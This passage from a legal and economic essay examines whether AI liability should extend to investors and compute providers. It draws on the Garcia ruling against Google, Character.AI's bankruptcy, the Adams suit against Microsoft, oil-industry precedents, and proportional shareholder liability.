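Google's relationship with Character.AI was much closer than Twitter's with its users. The court was deciding only whether the mother's case could continue, so it had to assume her factual allegations were true. She alleged that Character.AI's two founders had built a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start their own company.

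In May 2023, Google agreed to supply the company with cloud computing, including specialised AI chips. In exchange, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, so it was both a supplier and an investor. In August 2024, the company announced a $2.7bn deal to license its model to Google. Google rehired the founders and gave up the note.

Google argued that, as an investor and service provider, it had not aided or abetted anything. The court disagreed on both knowledge and assistance. On knowledge, the court relied on Google's own research. Employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, and internal reports had allegedly found LaMDA defective. The court reasoned that if Character.AI was built on LaMDA, Google could plausibly have known that the company was distributing a defective product.

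On the question of assistance, the court pointed to the allegation that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's chips. It distinguished *Taamneh* because Google sold these services only to highly sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

| | Social media companies in *Taamneh* | Cox | Google in *Garcia*, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | User accounts | Internet access | Cloud chips and AI technology |
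| Who could use it | Almost anyone | Almost anyone in its area | A few sophisticated customers |
| Fitted to the customer's needs | No | No | Yes |
| What the supplier knew | ISIS was using its platform | Some customers kept infringing | Its own staff had found dangers in the underlying model |
| Result | Not liable | Not liable | Claim went ahead, then settled |

Many deals between compute providers and frontier developers would fall on Google's side of this distinction. Amazon, for instance, built a huge data-centre complex, Project Rainier, for Anthropic to use, and could hardly claim that any customer could have ordered it. A start-up renting a few hundred standard chips by the hour is more like one of Cox's customers.

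However, the Supreme Court decided *Cox* ten months after the Florida order and used "tailored" more narrowly. The Florida court asked whether Google had adapted its service to the customer, while the Supreme Court asked whether the service was suited to the wrong itself. A data centre designed around a developer's training runs easily meets the first test, but it would meet the second only if it had no substantial lawful use, which is almost never true. A supplier facing a claim like *Garcia* today would presumably argue for the Supreme Court's test.

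The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the order "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry. Goldman pointed out that the court could not yet consider what Google had done about its employees' concerns after 2021, or what Character.AI had changed in the product. If Google believed the problem was fixed, it did not have actual knowledge of a defect. Evidence about the cloud contract might also have shown that Google's service was less special than the mother alleged.

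### Component parts

The other claim against Google did not require Google to have known of the danger. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a component that was not defective if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

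The alleged component was Google's AI technology, not its chips. Google replied that it had published the research behind LaMDA for anyone to use. The court accepted that the app's use of similar public technology would not make Google a component supplier. But the mother had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and that the model was "initially built at Google". The cloud deal served as evidence that Google had taken part in building its models into the app.

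The court contrasted this with an earlier case about a company that designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration was not substantial participation, because most components are designed to fit into a finished product. By that reasoning, a chip maker that only ensures its chips work well for training faces little risk of liability. A chip that calculates correctly is not defective even if the model trained on it turns out to be dangerous.

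A plaintiff using this theory must also persuade a court that an AI system is a product, since strict product liability does not cover services. The Florida court treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas its chatbots expressed. Goldman considers that distinction meaningless, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does.

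Goldman also worried that companies licensing their models to others could become strictly liable for whatever their licensees build. Those companies might then offer only their own finished products. Component liability would affect a pure compute provider less, but a cloud company that also supplies models, engineers or safety filters would have a reason to supply only hardware.

### The supplier that looks

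Requiring actual knowledge protects suppliers that don't investigate, as two of the Florida court's banking examples show. Investors who lost money in a Ponzi scheme could sue Wells Fargo because the bank's own fraud investigator had looked into the fraudster's accounts and found unusual activity. But a claim against State Street failed because the bank had merely disregarded "red flags".

The same problem arises in the running example, where an accident has a 2% chance of happening and would do $90bn of harm. Suppose the developer's cloud provider is rich enough to pay. If the provider never sees the safety tests, victims have a 5% chance of proving that it knew of the danger, so its expected liability is 2% × 5% × $90bn, or $0.09bn. If it reads a failed test and keeps serving the developer, the victims' chance rises to 50% and its expected liability rises to $0.9bn.

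Suppose the provider reads the test results and insists on a safety measure that halves the risk. If victims still have a 50% chance of winning, the provider can expect to pay $0.45bn, five times as much as if it had never read the results. Reading them would save it money only if insisting on the measure also cut the victims' chance of winning to below 10%. That could happen, because a provider that demanded a fix looks less like a knowing accomplice, but its lawyers could not be sure of it in advance.

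A developer's misreport can protect its supplier. If the developer gives the cloud company the same false risk figure it gives the public, the cloud company can say it was deceived too. The cloud company therefore has a reason to accept a reassuring report without asking for the underlying results, much as the employer Arlen describes, which is liable for its employees' crimes, has a reason not to look for them.

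Suing a supplier over the misreport itself would be harder still. Unless the supplier drafted, approved or spread the false safety report, a court would probably find that it had helped the developer train the model but not misreport its risks. Investors suing under securities law would face similar obstacles, as the earlier rulings on suppliers and advisers show.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

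No court decided whether Google was liable. On January 7, 2026, documents filed in federal courts showed that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including two suicides, according to Law360's case page for *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The terms, including how much Google contributed, are not public.

State governments have not always sued the supplier. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character Technologies and its two founders but not Google. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed in May, names only Character Technologies. A state that mainly wants to change how a chatbot behaves needs a rich defendant less than a bereaved family does.

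Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50m in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company called its legal costs enormous but admitted that its business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

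Character.AI spent most of its money on computing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, found in the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $13.8m a month on computing in 2024, $10m a month in 2025, and $56.1m in the first eight months of 2026, about $342m in all. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8–9m a month, even after moving to cheaper chips and adapting other companies' models instead of training its own.

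Character.ai's auction in December raised far less than the company had spent on computing. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32m in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7m, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20m for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain of the company's legal claims. The court planned to hear the proposed sales on December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to complete them by the end of the month.

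The bids total about $52m, but that may not be enough to repay most of the debt. The debt, given only as "more than $50m", could be much larger, and the company had not filed a full list of its assets and liabilities by mid-October. If it kept losing money at August's rate, it would use up more than $20m between the bankruptcy filing and the planned completion of the sales. Lawyers and bankers working on the bankruptcy also normally get paid before ordinary creditors.

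The $2.7bn that Google agreed to pay in 2024 would have covered these debts many times over, but much of it reportedly went to buy out the company's shareholders. Limited liability normally lets shareholders keep such payments. Creditors can sometimes recover them if the company was insolvent when it paid or the payment made it insolvent.

### Suppliers and victims in the same queue

When a developer goes bankrupt, its suppliers compete with the people it has injured for its assets. Unless a supplier holds collateral, both are normally unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left in proportion to what the developer owes them. Google could be among the creditors if the developer still owes it for cloud services, and the larger that debt, the less victims would recover.

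Suppose a bankrupt developer has $40m left for unsecured creditors. It owes $50m to injured families and $30m to its cloud supplier.

| Rule | Families receive | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $25m | $15m |
| Supplier has collateral worth at least $30m | $10m | $30m |
| Families come first | $40m | Nothing |
| Equal shares, and supplier is liable for the families' shortfall | $50m | $15m, but it pays out $25m |

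Under the third rule, the supplier can lose no more than its unpaid bills, and it could avoid that loss by asking for payment in advance. Only the last rule can cost it more. A bankruptcy court can already move a creditor behind the others, but only with proof of misconduct, and a supplier that merely sent its bills has done nothing wrong.

Suppliers can also get paid early. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, reports that Character Technologies asked the bankruptcy court for permission to pay up to $2.5m of old debts to the vendors that store its data and run its platform. The company feared losing the platform if those vendors left, and victims have no similar leverage.

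On the same day, the company asked the court to confirm a worldwide freeze on legal action against it. Bankruptcy imposes this freeze automatically, but it usually protects only the bankrupt company. A family with a good legal claim against a solvent supplier could therefore still sue that supplier. Extended liability would be most valuable to victims in such cases.

According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is also asking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. A buyer on those terms can run the chatbots without owing damages for earlier injuries, and the injured people have to claim against the money from the sale.

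Some users may not know that they need to file a claim. The company has had about 163 million users and, as Rijo reports, does not regard them as creditors. It planned to announce the bankruptcy on its blog and platform instead of writing to each user. Someone who later connects an injury to the app may have missed the deadline to claim. Courts sometimes make an exception. In 2016, a federal appeals court let owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches sue the company that bought GM's business, because the old GM had not properly told them about the sale.

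### The Adams suit against Microsoft

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams made a more direct claim against a compute provider when it sued Microsoft, along with OpenAI and Sam Altman, in a California state court. Adams was an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid delusions, including the belief that his mother was conspiring against him.

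The estate's complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week. It also alleges that Microsoft approved the model's 2024 release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. These allegations are not court findings.

The estate alleges that Microsoft consented to a particular release, a claim that does not depend on Microsoft's data centres. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the social media companies had simply failed to stop ISIS. Microsoft's decision would be a substantial cause of what followed if OpenAI needed its consent, but would matter much less if OpenAI could have gone ahead without it.

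Knowledge would be harder to prove. A company can know that testing was short without knowing that the model was defective, and a week of tests might have found nothing alarming. A negligence claim would avoid this difficulty, because the claimant would only have to show that Microsoft took on a duty to review the model and reviewed it carelessly. English courts take a similar approach to parent companies.

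Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Extended liability should encourage this kind of monitoring. But if sitting on the board exposes Microsoft to liability, other suppliers might refuse to join similar boards. Lenders faced a similar choice about monitoring borrowers after the Fleet Factors ruling.

Even if Microsoft did approve the release, that would not by itself make it a party to any misreport about the testing.

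### What a compute provider can see

Making compute providers liable could improve risk reports only if the providers could tell when the reports were false. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and others, 2024) proposed using cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Among other tasks, they would keep records, check some of what customers report, and cut off customers that break the rules. The proposal relies largely on information that providers already collect for billing and managing their data centres.

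A provider knows which account ordered the chips, how many it used and when. From this it can estimate how much computation a training run involved:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that during training. A customer using 50,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York reporting laws, in about 58 days. Even without knowing how efficiently the customer used the chips, the provider could calculate that the run involved at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

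Such records could expose some misreports, such as a developer's claim that its model fell below the threshold, or that it had paused training in a month when 50,000 chips were running at full power. The provider would have more trouble checking a promise to reserve a share of computing for safety research, like the one the states accuse OpenAI of breaking. It sees the customer's total computing use, but not what each job is for unless the customer uses separate accounts.

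| Question about the developer | Can a cloud provider usually answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Yes, unless it hides behind another company |
| How many chips did it use, and when? | Yes |
| Was it training a model or running one for users? | Often, from patterns in power use and network traffic |
| How much computation did the whole model need? | Only if the developer used no other provider |
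| Did the model fail a dangerous-capability test? | No, unless the developer shares the result |
| Does the published risk figure match the internal one? | No, unless the developer shares both |

If a developer split a training run of 10^26 operations equally between two clouds, each provider would see only half the operations. A company that sells chips outright sees less, because it may know only who bought them and how many. Even an exact count of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power.

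The most important misreports concern the last two rows of the table. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data, and some chips can encrypt a workload so that the data centre's owner cannot read it. A provider that searched a developer's files for failed tests would lose customers and might break its contract. It could instead require the developer to share test results as a condition of service, as an investor might, but it would then have the knowledge that an aiding-and-abetting claim requires.

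Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers would not fill this gap. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and ownership. The proposal did not cover American developers or require providers to collect safety evaluations.

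Export controls come closer to imposing a duty to pay attention. In May 2025, the department warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew that certain customers, in China for instance, would use their services to train models for weapons or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs. Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly likely, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts.

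If the same definition applied to misreports, a cloud provider could not avoid liability by refusing to read a test result it had good reason to think was bad. It would still not be liable if it had no warning signs and no right to see the results. Most compute providers will be in that position unless their contracts give them access to the developer's evaluations.

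## Would capital and compute move to places with less oversight?

Some capital and compute would probably move, but how much depends on whether a backer can escape liability by moving. After the United States greatly increased liability for oil spills in 1990, the biggest oil companies carried more of their own oil instead of leaving it to weaker shippers. They had reason to fear having to pay for a spill whoever carried the oil. There is some evidence that companies handed dangerous jobs to smaller firms when they could keep none of the liability by doing so.

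Backers might leave, as some banks did after the Fleet Factors ruling. They might stay but stop monitoring, as would follow from Arlen's argument if monitoring produces evidence against them. Or they and the developer might restructure so that a court could seize little. If backers leave, a dangerous project may at least lose its funding. In the other two cases the project goes ahead, with less oversight or less money at stake.

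### Putting assets out of reach

Che and Spier describe how New York taxi owners restructured in the 1990s. An owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, giving lenders first claim on them, and large fleets split into companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded $3.2m to one man who was permanently disabled in an accident, but he could not collect it and settled for $132,000.

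An AI developer could do the same with its chips. In the earlier example, a $0.5bn safety measure cuts the chance of an accident on a $30bn project from 2% to 1%. If the developer also owns $25bn of chips, an accident would cost it $55bn, so the measure is worth $0.55bn and the developer takes it. Now suppose the developer borrows $25bn against the chips and pays the money to its shareholders. The lender can always take the chips, so it charges no interest. The developer now has only $30bn to lose, so the measure is worth $0.3bn and the developer skips it. The victims of an accident would get nothing.

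The shareholders gain about $0.45bn on average from this manoeuvre, which is less than 2% of the loan. Legal fees or a slightly higher interest rate could cancel that gain. In Che and Spier's model, a firm borrows until the waste on the last dollar borrowed equals its chance of insolvency. When accidents are rare, it is hardly worth borrowing just to avoid paying for them. The bigger worry is that developers and their suppliers already borrow against chips for ordinary commercial reasons, which has the same effect on victims.

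Lender liability removes the gain. If the lender had to pay whatever the developer could not, it would charge for the risk of a $90bn bill, and the manoeuvre would leave the shareholders about $1.35bn worse off. Che and Spier therefore favour lender liability more than Pitchford, who took the firm's assets as given. They find that lender liability is better than no rule, even when the lender cannot monitor the firm, if firms can hide borrowed money cheaply enough.

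Che and Spier prefer a different rule, under which a lender would keep first claim on the amount the project needs and any further borrowing would rank behind the victims' claims. The firm could then borrow cheaply for the project but would gain nothing by borrowing more. A regulator would have to estimate what the project needs without relying on what the firm borrowed. That is easy for a taxi but much harder for an AI developer, which can nearly always say it needs more chips.

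The model also applies to a company that rents its equipment from its parent. If the company causes an accident, victims cannot claim the equipment because the company does not own it.

### Choosing different partners

Extended liability can also change which firms do business with each other. *The "Polluter Pays Principle"* (Boyd and Ingberman, 1996) compares two ways of dividing a polluter's unpaid damages among the firms that buy from it. Under proportional liability, each buyer owes only its own share, while under joint and several liability, a rich buyer also owes whatever the poorer ones cannot pay.

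Suppose a developer with $10bn causes the $90bn accident and has two cloud suppliers, a giant and a small firm with $2bn. Each supplier's share of the remaining $80bn is $40bn. Under proportional liability, the giant pays $40bn, the small firm pays $2bn and the victims lose $38bn. Under joint and several liability, the giant pays $78bn and the victims lose nothing. Joint and several liability therefore gives the giant a strong reason not to share a customer with a supplier that couldn't pay its own share.

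In Boyd and Ingberman's model, rich partners want to deal with well-capitalised polluting producers, which leaves poor partners with poorly capitalised ones. This wastes money if one large producer could have served everyone more cheaply. Proportional liability is still always better than holding only the producer liable, provided that the producer can charge partners different prices. Joint and several liability is even better when sharing a producer saves so much that all the partners stay together. But when the savings are moderate, it can make partners split between producers and leave society worse off than if only the producer were liable.

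As Feess and Hege summarise it, Boyd and Ingberman's 1997 article, *The Search for Deep Pockets*, also argues that a liable partner invests too little, because its capital makes production cheaper but gives victims more to claim. Boyd and Ingberman therefore prefer compulsory insurance. Feess and Hege describe another way to avoid liability, in which a firm replaces a bank that knows it well with bonds held by many small investors. No single bondholder is then worth suing, and none has much reason to monitor the firm.

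### Small firms in dangerous industries

The most widely cited evidence that companies evade liability comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990). They studied the years 1967 to 1980, when courts and regulators became tougher about slow-acting hazards such as workplace carcinogens. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US by about 20%, and argued that large firms had closed hazardous operations and contracted the work out.

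That estimate rests on comparisons between industries. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, objects that researchers making such comparisons can mistake other differences between industries for the effect of liability. Hazardous industries might have gained small firms for other reasons, such as new technology or foreign competition.

Alberini and Austin (2002) compared toxic spills in states that made polluters pay for any spill with those in states that made them pay only if they had been negligent. Spills were less likely in the stricter states, except among the smallest firms. We would expect this if the smallest firms were judgment-proof, and it means that moving dangerous work to them would undo some of the benefit of strict liability. Boomhower has the same reservation about this study, because states that choose strict liability may also inspect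 plants more often.

Some backers and employers also appear to stay involved but supervise less. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) cites James Rebitzer's research on the petrochemical industry, where employer liability rules encouraged large companies to leave the training and supervision of some workers to contractors, even though the large companies were often better placed to do it. Feess and Hege cite a 1998 study by Kroszner and Strahan, which found that fear of liability kept creditors off company boards.

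### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability limits and let states set their own. Of the 23 coastal states, 20 set no limit on corporate liability. Shipping companies and President George H. W. Bush warned that responsible firms would leave the trade to operators with old ships and few assets.

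Brooks uses an example to show why capital and compute might not move to places with less oversight. A company can do a dangerous job itself or hire a judgment-proof contractor, which has only 500 in assets and so takes less care. The table shows the expected joint profit of the company and contractor.

| | Accident does 1,000 of damage | Accident does 2,000 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the job itself | 79 | 69 |
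| Contractor does it, and the company never pays the shortfall | 86 | 86 |
| Contractor does it, and the company always pays the shortfall | 76 | 56 |

If the company never has to pay for harm its contractor causes, doubling the damages from 1,000 to 2,000 raises its gain from hiring the contractor from 7 to 17. If it always has to pay, the doubling raises its loss from 3 to 13. The company hires the contractor only if its chance of having to pay is below 70% when damages are 1,000, or below about 57% when they are 2,000. Heavier liability therefore pushes work towards weak firms only when the hiring company is fairly safe from being sued.

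Oil companies could still suffer from a spill when a contractor shipped their oil. Some states made the cargo owner liable as well as the shipowner, courts could hold a company responsible for a contractor it controlled, and a spill would damage the oil company's reputation whether or not it was liable. Brooks used US Army Corps of Engineers records to see who carried crude oil between American ports.

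| Year | Total shipments (million tons) | Carried by about 20 major oil companies (million tons) | Majors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 178.4 | 48.7 | 27% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 29% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 67% |

In a single year, the major oil companies more than doubled the amount they carried. ARCO said that owning the ships gave it better control, and a senior Chevron shipping representative told Brooks much the same.

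The timing is odd, however, because the president did not sign the act until August 1990. If the majors' share had stayed at 29% until then, and they had carried every ton afterwards, their share for the whole year would have been only about 55%. Either some of the shift began earlier, perhaps because companies expected the law, or the records changed.

The figures also miss a lot of restructuring, because Brooks counted a major's shipping subsidiaries as part of the major. After the act, many companies moved their tankers into separate subsidiaries, often under unrelated names. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Ashland and Marathon sold their Great Lakes fleets. The majors kept control of most of their oil, but some also tried to limit the assets a court could take.

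A later dissertation, Wood's *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, compares ports instead of years. Tankers owned by major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports where the cargo owner was also liable. This supports Brooks and tests extended liability more closely, because the cargo owner is somewhat like a backer. But other differences between ports, such as which refineries they serve, could also explain the result.

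### Making Texas drillers buy cover

In Texas, an oil driller is supposed to plug a well when it stops producing, since an open well can pollute groundwater. Many small drillers went bankrupt instead of plugging their wells. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect 68% of the penalties it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, mostly because the companies had gone out of business.

A 2001 law required every driller to post a bond. Most bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the driller left a mess. Reliable firms typically paid 1–3% of that sum a year, while risky ones paid far more. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its licence, and the renewal month depended only on when the firm had first applied. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet.

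| Outcome | Change after the bond rule |
|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry | About 6% left at once, on top of the usual 9% or so a year |
| Oil output of the smallest 80% of firms, among those that stayed | Down about 4% |
| Output of the largest 20% | No clear change |
| Share of departing firms that left unplugged wells | Down by about half |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per well | Down 14–19% |
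| Well blowouts | Down 44–67% |

The firms that left had broken 42% more rules per well than those that stayed, and other operators took over 88% of the departing firms' leases. The published version, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), concludes that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that water-protection violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones.

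The evidence on firms leaving is stronger than the evidence on pollution, which comes mainly from comparing the years before and after the law. Something else might have improved safety at the same time, although Boomhower found no other rule change that would explain the improvement and no similar sudden drop in blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana.

The bonds covered only a few thousand dollars per well, far less than the worst accident could cost, yet they seem to have driven out some of the worst firms. But Texas had an advantage that an AI regulator may lack, because a driller that disliked the rule could not move the oil to another state.

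The rule also did not end the practice of passing liabilities to weak firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in Texas, California, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller firms. According to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that large firms had passed to small ones were about nine points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large firms kept.

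Some of these sales may be sensible, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well producing for longer. An AI company might also have good reasons to license an ageing model to a start-up, which would then bear most of the liability for it.

### Who pays for frontier AI, and who owns the computers

A few large companies provide much of the money for frontier AI. Google pays for its own research. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110bn of new investment, with $50bn from Amazon and $30bn each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Anthropic now relies more on the stock market, and chip and cloud companies provided only a little over a fifth of the money it raised in November 2026.

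Public shareholders resemble the scattered bondholders that Feess and Hege describe. They can sell their shares but can't inspect a model. If liability led a developer to replace a few large investors with thousands of small ones, the developer would keep its funding but lose the large investors' oversight.

The owners of computing power are more varied. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of chips and have other businesses that victims could claim against. Specialised cloud firms have much less for victims to claim against. CoreWeave, one of the largest, owed almost $19bn by September 2025, up from about $8bn at the end of 2024. It buys many of its chips through subsidiaries set up for the purpose, and lenders take the chips and the customer contracts as security.

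Special-purpose companies exist to own a single project. In October 2025, Meta arranged for one to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27bn. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the company, and Meta owns the rest. Bond investors provided most of the money, and Meta rents the site. That month, xAI reportedly planned a similar arrangement worth up to $20bn, in which a separate company would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI.

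| Host | What it owns | What victims might reach if the host were liable |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | Chips, data centres and many other businesses | Possibly the full $90bn |
| Specialised cloud firm | Chips that its lenders have first claim on | Whatever remains after the lenders |
| Special-purpose company | One site or one batch of chips | Very little until the bondholders are paid |

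These companies adopted such structures to borrow more or to keep the debt off their own accounts, not to escape liability for AI accidents, which hardly anyone has yet imposed on a host. But a backer that wanted to avoid a new liability rule could use the same structures.

The rule would also give a price advantage to hosts with fewer assets that victims could seize. If the risk of a $90bn accident is 2%, a rich host liable for the whole amount expects to pay $1.8bn, but a host with only $5bn that victims could seize expects to pay $0.1bn. The $1.7bn difference is large for a project that needs $10bn of investment.

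But weak hosts pay more to borrow. CoreWeave paid 9% or more on bonds it sold in mid-2025, roughly twice what the largest cloud companies were paying. An extra four percentage points of interest on $10bn would add $1.6bn over four years and cancel nearly all of the weak host's cost advantage. If the risk of an accident were higher, the weak host would be clearly cheaper even with the extra interest.

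### Moving abroad

Developers could also rent computers in other countries. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in their data and China about 15%. The Gulf states are trying to catch up. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. That November, xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-backed company.

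A host like G42 may have plenty of money, but an American victim might struggle to sue it in the United States or collect from it abroad. That would make foreign hosting attractive if the law held only the host liable. Foreign hosting would protect the developer much less, because the developer would still have American customers, staff and assets. California and New York regulate the developer, and it cannot avoid their rules just by training its models abroad. The US government also has leverage over foreign hosts, because they need its permission to import the best American chips. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

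### Are there enough substitutes?

Frontier training may be too expensive to move to weak firms. A gigawatt of AI data centre cost about $50bn in 2025. Few companies can spend that much, and a small host cannot borrow it without a customer that lenders trust. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Meta promised to cover part of the Hyperion investors' loss if it left early and the site had fallen in value. Google guaranteed $3.2bn of the rent that Fluidstack, a small cloud company, owed to the data-centre owner TeraWulf.

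In each of these cases, a rich company backs the weak one. If the law could hold the rich company liable, moving the chips into a smaller firm would achieve little, and Brooks's argument would apply. The rich company might then prefer to run the data centre itself, or buy the developer, to control a risk it had to pay for anyway. If the law held only the legal owner of the chips liable, the rich company could keep the benefits of the project and leave the liability with a firm that couldn't pay.

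The argument from cost is also much stronger for training than for running a finished model. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working closely together, but a developer can spread the work of running it over many smaller hosts and switch between them fairly easily. Many accidents would happen while people or other software are using the model. A rule that applied to every host might therefore leave training where it is but push some of the riskiest use towards firms with little to lose.

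Financial backers are also scarcer than hosts. A company that has put $30bn into a developer cannot withdraw it quickly, but it can decline to invest in the next round. Liability is therefore more likely to slow new funding than to cause a sudden exit. Smaller developers would be affected first, because large ones can raise money from the public.

### What flight would look like

Nobody has yet tested extended liability on AI companies, but its effects would leave traces. Most of them could also have innocent causes.

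| Possible sign of flight | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts drop the right to see test results or suspend service | Contracts that listed companies file with securities regulators | The developer gained bargaining power |
| Investors give up board or observer seats | Company announcements and filings | Competition law |
| Developers move work to hosts with few unpledged assets | Hosts' accounts and loan documents | The large clouds ran out of capacity |
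| Developers replace large investors with many small ones | Ownership disclosures and share offerings | The developer simply needed more money |
| Chips move into separate companies that rent them back | Bond and lease documents | Cheaper borrowing |

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the two companies' relationship. If a liability law had taken effect that summer, people could easily have blamed it for Microsoft's decision.

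A legislature could make the effect easier to detect by phasing the rule in, as Texas did. If the rule applied first to backers whose contracts happened to come up for renewal early, researchers could compare those contracts with the ones that had yet to change. They would need to know which host had the chips and how much that host would have left for victims after paying its secured lenders, compared with the harm for which it could be liable. If work moved from hosts with hundreds of billions of dollars to hosts with almost nothing, and safety terms weakened at the same time, a chip shortage alone would be hard to accept as the explanation.

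## How could a rule reach backers without punishing oversight?

A rule can reach backers without punishing oversight if a backer's liability depends on how much it has committed to the developer, rather than on what it knows or how closely it supervises. Backers would still charge more for their money or computing power, and some would try to hold their stakes where courts cannot reach them. The main alternatives make rival developers share the cost, or protect backers entirely and require the developer to insure itself.

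### Charging shareholders in proportion

In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for torts. If a company could not pay the people it had injured, each shareholder would owe a part of the shortfall in proportion to its stake. If investors valued the developer in the running example at $30bn, and the $90bn accident left it with nothing, each dollar of shares would carry three dollars of liability. A fund with $2bn of shares would owe $6bn, and a saver with $1,000 would owe $3,000.

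Each shareholder would pay only its own part of the damages. If one were bankrupt, the victims would lose that part, so shareholders would not need to check each other's wealth. The rule would also not penalise oversight, because a shareholder that demands a safety audit would owe no more per share than one that does no monitoring.

Small shareholders would not need to monitor the developer, because liability would lower a dangerous company's share price and managers who own shares would lose money. But the price reflects only what investors believe. Under limited liability, convincing investors that the risk is 1% instead of 2% raises the developer's market value by 1% of $30bn, or $0.3bn. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, it raises that value by 1% of $120bn, or $1.2bn. A false report is then worth four times as much to shareholders who plan to sell before anyone finds out, although buyers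 also have four times as much reason to check it.

Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former securities regulator, replied in 1992 that shares would move to owners beyond the courts' reach. With a 2% risk, $1,000 of shares carries $60 of expected liability for an American pension fund, but none for an offshore company with no other assets. The offshore company can therefore outbid the pension fund by up to 6%. The pension fund could still profit from the developer's success through a derivative, a contract whose value follows the share price. After an accident, victims would be unable to collect from the shareholders.

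Grundfest's objection is strongest for listed shares, which are easy to trade. It is weaker for a company like Amazon or Microsoft, which openly invests billions in a developer and often also has a cloud contract with it. Such a company could hold its stake in the developer through a subsidiary with no other assets, so the rule would have to reach the ultimate owner.

California made shareholders liable for a company's debts in proportion to their shares until 1931. The economist Mark Weinstein later found no clear effect on share prices when the state dropped the rule. Investors may have thought they would seldom have to pay.

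### Capping the bill

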